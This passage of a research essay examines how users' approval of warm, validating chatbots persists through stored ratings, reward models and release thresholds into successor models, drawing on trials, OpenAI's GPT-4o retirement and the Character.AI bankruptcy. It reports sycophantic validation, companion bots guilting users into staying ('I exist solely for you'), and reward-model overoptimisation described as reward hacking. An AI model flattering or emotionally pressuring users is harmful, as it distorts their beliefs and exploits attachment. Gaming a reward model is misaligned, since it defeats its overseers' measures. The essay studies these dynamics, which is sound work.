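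Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

The finding about approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample average. This held for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was similar across subject areas. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average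 ratings.

Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so the comparison does not establish that they were rewarding the risky behaviour. People who ask a chatbot to confirm a theory or write a message for them may be easier to please than people who want working code, although the similar pattern across subjects makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

The result also concerns disempowerment potential, not attachment itself. Sharma and colleagues treated attachment as an "amplifying factor", something that may make disempowerment more likely without being a form of it. Conversations with stronger signs of attachment had disempowerment potential more often, and conversations with that potential got better ratings. But two positive correlations do not guarantee a third, so conversations with stronger signs of attachment may not have got better ratings. The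 result bears more directly on validation, since sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, their term for a reward model trained on preferences, would pass on this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured them.

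Selection on this behaviour was therefore weaker through the preference model than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest. A company that trained directly on thumbs ratings might get a different result. The preference model did not penalise the behaviour either, so any tendency Claude already had would have survived this stage of training. The grading was noisy and could have hidden a modest preference either way.

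### Warmth and displays of feeling

Evidence on warmth depends on what researchers ask people to rate. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from validation by rewriting the same replies in the voice of a close friend. The friendlier tone on its own did not significantly affect perceived quality or willingness to return. Each of the 804 participants read only one reply, so a small effect of tone could have gone undetected, but validation had a clear effect.

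*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of traits for much longer. A steering vector is a direction in the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Adding the vector strengthens a trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 at five strengths, written λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

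In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the positive-λ and negative-λ versions in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

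| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| They felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Relationship-seeking made the model more likeable without making it seem more helpful. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone did not raise perceived quality, and Meta's finding that training on hearts produced a more cheerful assistant. A company that asks annotators which reply is more helpful may reward warmth only a little. It is likely to reward warmth more if it asks which reply people liked, or counts hearts. A thumbs-up could mean that the user found the reply helpful or that they liked it.

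There is good evidence that people like relationship-seeking as a package, but this trial provides none that they reward self-disclosure or expressed affection separately. A version that joked and showed concern, but never claimed to have had a childhood, might have done just as well or better.

### Why selection may stop at a moderate level

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, below the most relationship-seeking setting, which people liked less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that a nearly human robot can cause.

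If approval peaks at a moderate level, selection should push a trait towards that level from either side. Suppose that approval, A, falls with the square of the distance from the peak:

A(λ) = A_max − c(λ − 0.5)²

The slope is then 2c(0.5 − λ). If fitness follows approval and the variance stays the same, the selection term in Price's equation is proportional to this slope, so selection is 44% as strong at λ = 0.28 as at λ = 0. Selection disappears at λ = 0.5 and reverses above it, so user feedback alone would make a model that starts out gushing become cooler.

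Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their test model at λ = 0.28. If so, feedback would still favour an increase, though less strongly than before. If each new model closed half of the remaining distance to the peak at 0.5, the next three would be at about 0.39, 0.45 and 0.47. However, the trial tested only five settings, so it could not locate the peak exactly, and the peak may be elsewhere for other models or in other countries.

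The peak limits how far selection pushes the trait, but this does little to ease concerns about attachment, because people became most attached at the level they found most appealing. A company that adjusted the trait purely to please its users would end up near the setting that produces the strongest bonds, even if it didn't intend to.

Trends across models loosely fit this account. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024. We would expect this difference if validation had already reached the level users like best and relationship-seeking had not. But developers have also worked to reduce sycophancy, which could explain the difference equally well.

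### How use changes later demand

Approval also changed over the month. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the others. At that pace, the gap would have closed after about 12 more conversations, but the trial ended before then. Ratings from new users therefore overstate how much long-term users enjoy these traits.

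Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and faster among people with more relationship-seeking versions of the AI. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

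Preference data and engagement data could therefore diverge as users stay longer. Someone whose enjoyment has faded may stop pressing thumbs-up but keep coming back, so a measure of return visits might still favour a trait that ratings no longer favour. The trial supports this only indirectly, because participants followed a set schedule of conversations and it could not measure how often they would have returned by choice. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the model, which suggests that the reported sadness was more than politeness to the researchers.

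The 5.8-point rise in the intention to seek AI companionship matters most for what happens after retirement. The estimate adjusts for participants' intentions before the trial (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5 points). A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Repeated use of a warm model may therefore leave people wanting the same from its successor, which would strengthen renewed selection.

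The effect is modest, and stated intentions predict behaviour only weakly. The figure also compares two altered groups, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from relationship-seeking versions raising demand and how much from cold ones lowering it. If cold versions did lower demand, a cooler successor might gradually reduce what a warm model had built up.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people, users of a validating chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, whereas feelings of understanding declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The studies differed in the trait they varied, the country and how they measured understanding. The results may also differ because people tire of a chatbot's displays of personality sooner than of being told they are right. If so, long-term feedback would favour validation more reliably than self-disclosure or simulated emotion.

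### Memory, persona stability and goodbyes

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people easily noticed when a model remembered them, but memory did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful, though it did make the model seem slightly more like a friend. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. Among models without memory, relationship-seeking versions also seemed more personalised than others, so a warm manner may partly create the impression that a model knows its user. However, a month of short conversations is a limited test, and losing several years of shared history could matter far more.

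The evidence on persona stability comes from how users react when a company changes a chatbot's persona. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews research on Reddit posts about two such changes: the removal of erotic role-play from Replika, a companion app, and OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both led users to express more loss, and Replika users reacted more strongly. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to long for its earlier version. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, with only a pet ranking higher.

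This shows that some people value a stable persona, but ordinary ratings can hardly select for one, because a thumbs-up applies to a single reply or conversation and stability can only be judged across replies months apart. To measure its effect, a company would have to compare users whose model changed with users whose model stayed the same, and follow both groups for some time. Complaints and cancelled subscriptions are more likely than a reward model to make a company preserve a persona.

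Expressed affection can increase engagement in ways that users might not endorse. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which had chatbots that used emotional pressure when someone tried to leave. One chatbot said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages significantly increased engagement in a general sample. Meta's training on hearts had produced quick, cheerful farewells, whereas rewarding a model for the number of further messages can favour replies that make users feel guilty about leaving.

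De Freitas also gives a reason not to apply findings about companion apps directly to general assistants. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may just find it odd if the assistant says it needs them.

### The cost in accuracy

Companies also train models to be accurate, and this may work against warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer make more mistakes and are more sycophantic. False statements in the training replies are unlikely to explain the loss of reliability, because the replies were rewritten under instructions to add empathy, reassurance and closeness while keeping every factual detail. A likelier explanation is that a model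 trained to sound like a trusted friend also becomes more reluctant to contradict people.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest why a company might miss such a drawback. They gave their four versions two tests. One used general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, with no sign of what the user thought. In the other, based on the TruthfulQA question set, a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer.

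| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

A company that tested only general knowledge would conclude that sycophancy did no harm. The strongly sycophantic version is an extreme case, since it was instructed to give way. The mildly sycophantic version is closer to a supportive assistant that someone might release. It could still point out mistakes gently, yet it scored 15 points below the default.

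Users may not notice this loss of accuracy either. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on emails they had written. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions, so participants had little reason to rate a more agreeable assistant lower. Accuracy can limit warmth only if a company measures how accurate the model is when a user pressures it, and gives the result enough weight.

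### Whether a few attached users can matter

One objection is that attached users are too few to influence training. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day before it removed the model, and it has estimated that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, about 0.3% of their sample. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and 0.15% of that is 1.35 million people. But training depends on shares, so the absolute number doesn't answer the objection.

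What counts is the group's share of the feedback. If a group makes up a share p of users, and each member gives k times as many ratings as other users, the group's share of all ratings is:

s = pk / (1 − p + pk)

The factor k multiplies how much people use the model by how often they rate it. Someone who sends ten times as many messages and rates five times as large a fraction of them has a k of 50.

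Suppose attached users prefer a warm reply to a cool one 75% of the time, a margin of 50 percentage points. The table shows the overall margin for warmth if everyone else slightly prefers warm replies (51% to 49%) or slightly prefers cool ones.

| Ratings per attached user, relative to others (k) | Their share of ratings, if they are 0.15% of users | Overall margin if others slightly prefer warmth | Overall margin if others slightly prefer coolness |
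|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | +2.1 points | −1.9 points |
| 10 | 1.5% | +2.7 points | −1.2 points |
| 50 | 7.0% | +5.4 points | +1.6 points |
| 100 | 13.1% | +8.3 points | +4.8 points |

If attached users rate no more often than anyone else, the objection is right about them, and the majority's mild preference decides the outcome. If the majority slightly prefers coolness, attached users begin to outvote it when each gives about 27 times as many ratings as other users. That ratio is high, but not absurd for people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, since most users rarely rate anything. The actual ratio, k, is unknown.

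The calculation pools all ratings, but a reward model scores a reply in the context of a conversation. It can learn that people like warmth when they are lonely and dislike it when they are debugging code. Suppose attached users supply 0.15% of all ratings, entirely in personal conversations, and personal conversations receive 2% of all ratings. Attached users then supply 7.5% of the ratings in personal conversations. Feedback from programmers does little to reduce their influence in these conversations, where a bond is most likely to form.

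Other people in those conversations may want much the same thing without being attached. In the survey that preceded the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose assistants. The daily share alone is more than 25 times OpenAI's 0.15%, although the two figures come from different populations and measure different things.

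A small group's influence also depends on what the company measures. Heavy users count for more if it measures total messages or conversation length, but not if it measures the share of people who return each day, because someone who sends 300 messages and someone who sends three each count once. In an A/B test judged by daily return, a group making up 0.15% of users can shift the result by at most 0.15 percentage points, even if every member would leave one version and stay with the other.

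Attached users also have influence as paying customers. Only subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% of daily users who did were a larger share of customers than of users. If one daily user in twenty paid, they would have been 2% of paying daily users. Subscription money doesn't train a model, but it can affect what managers ask for. This group's subscriptions weren't enough to stop OpenAI from removing GPT-4o, but making its successor warm enough to keep them subscribed would cost far less than running an old model for them.

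## What outlasts a retired model, and for how long

A user's liking for a warm reply can outlast the model that wrote it. The company may still have the user's rating, a reward model trained on that rating, or a release rule it set while the old model was popular. Some of these last much longer than others, and deleting one does not necessarily remove the rest.

### What a company can carry over

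| Carrier | How it acts on a successor | What ends its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ratings and comparisons | The company trains a new reward model on them | Deleting them or leaving them out of the next training set |
| Trained reward models | They score the successor's replies | Replacing them |
| Saved prompts and conversations | The successor practises on them and may copy their tone | Collecting new ones |
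| The old model's weights | The company starts the successor's training from them | Starting from a different model |
| Release thresholds | The successor has to match the old model's results | Setting a new threshold |
| Written design goals | Staff write instructions and training examples to fit them | Rewriting them |

A reward model keeps what it learned from ratings even if the company deletes all of them. The company can go on using it to score new models, as Meta did with its heart predictor.

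Saved conversations can influence a successor's style even without ratings, as Meta's emoji experiment suggested. Old prompts also determine which situations the successor is trained on. If many of them come from people who confided in the retired model, much of that training will involve intimate conversation.

A release threshold can preserve a trait even if no old data enters training. Suppose a company releases a successor only if users prefer it to the old model in at least half of side-by-side comparisons, and the old model's extra warmth adds 0.3 points to its Bradley-Terry score. A cooler successor that is otherwise equal will win only 43% of comparisons and fail. To pass, it has to be 0.3 points better at something else. But a threshold can also work against a trait. When OpenAI compared GPT-5's sycophancy with GPT-4o's, it was using the old model's level as an upper limit.

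Written design goals contain no user data, so a privacy request cannot affect them. If managers see that people loved a warm model and write "be warm" into the plan for the next one, that instruction lasts until somebody changes it. Its link to users' behaviour is also the hardest to trace, because it passes through the managers' own judgement.

### Keeping or discarding old feedback

Companies often repeat reward-model training and reinforcement learning in rounds, each time with new comparisons of the latest model's replies. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). From the second round on, the company has to decide what to do with the comparisons and reward models from earlier rounds.

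Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the main options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large, 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, it chose between pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a much smaller reward model to predict its choices. They then trained a small chat model on the smaller reward model's scores. They could also score the finished chat model with the large model, which showed them when training had raised the smaller model's scores without improving the replies by the large model's standard. They call this overoptimisation, which is a form of reward hacking.

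They ran four rounds of each method, in nearly every case eight times with different random starting conditions.

| What happens to earlier rounds | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Train the reward model on the latest comparisons only | Much better than a single round |
| Sample from every round, keeping the total size constant | Slightly better than using the latest only |
| Pool all comparisons from every round | Best overall |
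| Average the scores of all reward models so far | About the same as using the newest reward model alone |
| Average the weights of all reward models so far | About the same, with some difference at moderate amounts of training |
| Use the lowest score that any reward model gives | Close to pooling, but only with larger reward models |

When the researchers ran only one round, the chat model's true score collapsed once training had moved it far from its starting point. The score did not collapse with any of the methods that updated the reward model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method.

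They also varied the chat model's starting point. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's model was the worst, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward model seldom recovered. A compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final models, improved steadily but could not fix the worst runs.

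The best combination therefore discarded the old chat model and kept all the old preference data. A company that followed this advice would retire each model completely, but the choices of that model's users would continue to shape every later model. Wolf and colleagues wanted an accurate reward model and did not study warmth or attachment.

These results are weaker evidence that old data is valuable in itself. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest set, and more data usually makes a better reward model. The sampling method is a fairer test because it kept the dataset the same size. Under that method, replacing most of the newest comparisons with older ones did no harm and may have helped slightly.

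The set-up also favoured old data in two ways. The simulated rater's taste never changed, whereas real users' tastes may. And when the researchers tested different ways of handling the data, each round restarted from the chat model that had written the first round's replies, so the oldest comparisons were always relevant to the start of training. A company that builds a successor model on a new base model does not have this advantage.

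### How quickly old feedback is diluted

If a company pools equal amounts of data from each round, the first round makes up a quarter of the set after four rounds. A growing service may collect more feedback each time, which dilutes the old data faster. A company that trains only on the latest data drops the first round entirely.

| Rounds so far | Latest data only | Pooling equal rounds | Pooling, with each round twice as large as the last |
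|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| 8 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

Users of a long-lived model can supply several rounds of preference data. If a model was in service for the first four of eight equal rounds, its users still account for half of the pooled data at the end. This could matter for a model as long-lived and as often updated as GPT-4o.

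Keeping old reward models as well as old data slows the dilution. Suppose a company pools its data and also averages the scores of all its reward models. After four rounds, the oldest reward model has been trained only on first-round data, which makes up a half, a third and a quarter of the training data for the later ones. The average share across the four models is 52%, compared with 25% for the newest model alone.

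Taking the lowest score does not dilute old preferences at all. A reply can score well only if every reward model, including the oldest, gives it a high score. If the oldest gives cool replies low scores, those replies will score low no matter how many newer reward models are added.

A quarter of the data can still decide the outcome when current users have only a mild preference. Suppose the retired model's users supply a quarter of the pool and chose the warmer of two replies 70% of the time, while later users supply the rest.

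| Later users who choose the warmer reply | Share in the pooled data | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | A strong preference for warmth |
| 50% | 55% | A mild preference for warmth |
| 45% | 51% | A very slight preference for warmth |

In the first case, deleting the old data would change nothing, because new feedback selects for the trait just as strongly. In the last case, current users prefer cooler replies, but the old data shifts the overall preference back to warmer ones. Carry-over therefore matters most when users' tastes have changed, or when a company collects feedback in a way that no longer rewards the trait.

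The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish old comparisons from new ones. If the two sets come from different kinds of conversation, the model may learn a separate preference for each kind, and the old preference could persist at full strength in the kind it came from.

### Why old feedback loses value

A reward model learns from differences between the replies that people compared. As a chat model changes, its replies differ from one another in new ways. Suppose the first round's comparisons were mostly between curt replies and friendly ones. A few rounds later, every reply is friendly, and the reward model must distinguish friendliness that suits the occasion from friendliness that doesn't. The old comparisons contain little information about that.

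Wolf and colleagues describe the same problem. Training changes the distribution of the chat model's replies, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. They measured the gap between the small and large reward models' scores. The gap grew again as the chat model moved beyond the replies in the training data, and it grew fastest in the first round.

But an inaccurate reward model can still have a strong influence, because it scores every reply, even those unlike anything in its training data. A reward model trained to score friendly replies above curt ones may also score effusive replies above friendly ones, though nobody expressed that preference. Old data can therefore exaggerate a trait as well as preserve it. The risk is greatest if the company keeps using a reward model after it stops checking the model against new ratings.

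Meta's results suggested that broad preferences, such as a liking for a cheerful tone, may remain useful longer than fine-grained ones. There is little public evidence on how well either kind transfers to a successor model with a new design.

### How long companies keep feedback

Privacy terms limit how long companies can keep the raw records. Companies revise these terms often, and the ones described here date from late 2025.

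Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. The five-year period also applied to feedback on Claude's replies. Users who later withdrew permission could keep their chats out of future training, but not out of models that Anthropic had already trained. Five years is many times longer than GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT.

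Google kept human-reviewed Gemini chats, along with any related feedback, for up to three years. It stored them separately from the user's account, so they remained even if the user deleted their activity. OpenAI generally removed deleted chats within 30 days, except where it had legal obligations to keep them or had already separated them from the user's identity. Meta allowed itself to train on conversations with its AI, set no fixed period for keeping them, and gave users in the United States no general way to opt out.

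A thumbs rating could override a user's opt-out from training at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If someone who had opted out rated a reply in ChatGPT, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's policy made a similar exception for material that users reported through its feedback tools. Someone who had opted out because their chats were personal could therefore make one available for training by giving a reply a thumbs up.

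These periods are upper limits on storage and do not show what a company trains on. A company can keep ratings for five years and use only last month's, or train a reward model in the first week and use it long after deleting the ratings.

No leading AI company publishes a record of which users' reactions to one model were used to train later ones. Even for GPT-4o, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI still uses any of the old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

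### Public preference datasets

Preference data that a company has published can remain available indefinitely. Anyone can copy it, and the company cannot recall those copies, even if it later removes the original.

In 2023, Chai Research released the data behind its engagement experiments, with identifying details removed. According to Irvine and colleagues, the dataset contains 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply. The labels include how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for a different reply and, in some cases, how many stars they gave. Anyone with a copy can still train a reward model to favour replies that keep people talking, even if the chatbot that wrote them has since been retired.

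Researchers routinely reuse such material. The 2025 experiment on iterated RLHF used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection released in 2023, and a reward model from the same project as its simulated rater. Han and colleagues used Anthropic's public set of paired choices to test their method at Meta. In both cases, people's preferences about much older models helped researchers study newer ones.

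It is unclear how much these datasets affect today's leading chat models. Large companies have far more feedback of their own, and Chai's chatbot used a 6-billion-parameter model whose replies would look dated beside a current assistant's. Public data probably matters more to small developers with too few users to collect enough feedback of their own. A developer building a companion app, for example, can start with evidence of what kept Chai's users talking.

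### User chats in the Character.AI bankruptcy

Conversations can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

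The service still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. People who use a chatbot this heavily leave a detailed record of what holds their attention.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the assets for sale included Character.AI's models, its training datasets and users' private conversations. According to the company's documentation, it trains its models on users' interactions. A buyer could infer preferences from the chats, as Chai did, even though chats are not ratings.

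On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by a venture fund, had won the bidding. The firm offered $24.7 million in cash, and other terms brought the value of its bid to more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, partly for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running, and user information will transfer so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that this is not a sale to a data buyer.

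Many attached users want that continuity. It would also give the buyer both channels through which traits can persist, the old records and the people still using the service. The buyer has not said whether it will train new models on the old chats.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction, put few limits on what the firm could do with the chats. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order approving the transfer without further consent from anyone. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and user consent were to lapse when the sale closed.

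A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to these terms. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data. The coalition counted more than 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

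Character.AI's privacy policy was ambiguous. It allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but a separate notice told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The court ordered that a privacy ombudsman be appointed to advise it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The law firm compares the earlier bankruptcy of the bookseller Borders, where the ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in before their data was transferred. The buyer, Barnes & Noble, replied that this would destroy the value of the deal. Such records are valuable largely because the new owner does not have to ask customers for them again.

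Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for AI training. The offer did not involve chatbot conversations, but it shows that a company's records can have a market as training data after the company fails.

Under the terms announced in December, the sale to Smirks and Pangs excludes the accounts, conversations and other associated data of users under 18, but it includes the company's AI models. If minors' chats helped to train those models, withholding the chats will not undo the training. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America similarly wrote to the judge that users' chats are built into the models, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*.

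The attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and any models trained on them. They cited cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required companies to destroy both. In 2022, for example, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on personal information from children under 13. Such an order can cover trait-carrying models that would remain if only the chats were deleted.

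To apply a similar order to Character.AI, someone would have to determine which models had learned from which chats. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied to it. Jones argues that the court should have those records reviewed before it allows the models to be sold.

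The judge had not approved the sale by early December. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, but the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The company expected to complete the sale around 31 December.

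## What the successors of retired models were like

Outsiders cannot see which records a company trained a model on, but they can examine its later models. If the argument about retirement is right, the preference for a trait persists after the model is retired, so a company that releases a less warm successor should soon face pressure to make it warmer. OpenAI's models since August 2025 are the best-documented test case.

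| Model or update | Change in manner |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Less validating than GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 update, mid-August 2025 | Warmer |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Better at recognising distress, less likely to encourage dependence |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | More conversational |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Further work on personality |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Less preachy, with fewer assumptions about users' feelings |

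### A cooler successor

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o had and pushed back against delusional thinking. Its main chat model scored just over a third as high as GPT-4o on OpenAI's sycophancy test, and its slower reasoning model scored even lower. Direct training against sycophancy had reversed much of the behavior that users' ratings had probably helped produce.

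Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. A laboratory at MIT found a significant improvement in how GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Of the problems these groups tested, addiction to chatbots is the closest to attachment, and GPT-5's improvement was least clear there.

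Some users called GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer about a week after launch. This sequence fits renewed selection for warmth better than carry-over from GPT-4o's preference data, although GPT-4o may have shaped what many of those users wanted from GPT-5.

User preferences also affected GPT-5 through its router, the component that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. This is direct evidence that current users' behaviour enters a successor's training, though it affects only which model replies. Both models scored low for sycophancy, so the router could not have restored much of GPT-4o's flattery.

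### How GPT-4o's users influenced later models

In mid-October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he was ready to let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

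The target in the message gave OpenAI a motive to make its models warmer. The message does not show that the target changed how anyone trained them, since a company can also gain daily users with better search or image generation. GPT-5.1 followed about a month later, so work on it had probably begun before the message.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT. It wrote that it had brought the model back in August 2025 because some paying subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said this feedback "directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2", and listed improvements to personality, better support for creative work, and new settings that let users choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

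OpenAI said it was announcing GPT-4o's retirement because these improvements were "now in place" and because most people had moved to GPT-5.2. By its own account, then, the company withdrew GPT-4o once it had built some of what users valued into the replacements. OpenAI's explanation is the most direct public statement in support of the argument's third step, that users' responses to one model shape its successors.

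However, the feedback OpenAI described was what users had told the company, not the kind that trains a reward model. Its influence may therefore have come entirely through written design goals, without any thumbs ratings.

The removal of GPT-4o also helped produce this feedback. While the model was available, users who liked its manner could press thumbs-up without OpenAI ever learning why. When OpenAI removed it, thousands of people explained in detail what they missed. Their protest brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT for only another six months, but OpenAI learned from their explanations which traits to rebuild.

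The statement calls for caution because OpenAI was trying to reassure customers who were about to lose a model they liked, and "directly shaped" could describe anything from a major change in training to a few new menu options. The settings also differ from a general increase in warmth because they let users choose a warm model without changing the default for everyone else. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many people use the settings or whether the default became warmer.

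Later feedback did not always favour more emotional language. GPT-5.2 irritated some users by saying things like "you're not broken" when they had not asked for comfort. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI drew on recent user feedback for GPT-5.3 Instant, which was supposed to make fewer assumptions about users' emotional states. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also described the new model's writing as less robotic and preachy. Users had apparently wanted GPT-4o's warmth back without being treated as fragile, so a reward model that had learned only to favour more reassurance would have served them badly.

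### Scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant contain no sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's, but they include a test for emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI said this test checks whether a model breaks the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A score of 1 means no reply broke the rules.

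OpenAI first used the test to compare two versions of GPT-5. The version from 15 August scored 0.507, so about half of its replies to the test's deliberately difficult conversations broke the rules. OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update, released on 3 October, that scored 0.976. The August version was apparently the one OpenAI had just made warmer, but the company published no score for GPT-5 from a week earlier, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra warmth had made the model worse.

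The rows below cover ChatGPT's default chat models and their immediate replacements. Scores can be compared only within a row, not across cards, because OpenAI keeps revising its tests. The same August version, for example, scored 0.507 in the October card and 0.688 in the November one.

| Card | Type of test | Scores for emotional reliance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (August) 0.507, GPT-5 (October) 0.976 |
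| November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (August) 0.688, GPT-5 (October) 0.986, GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945 |
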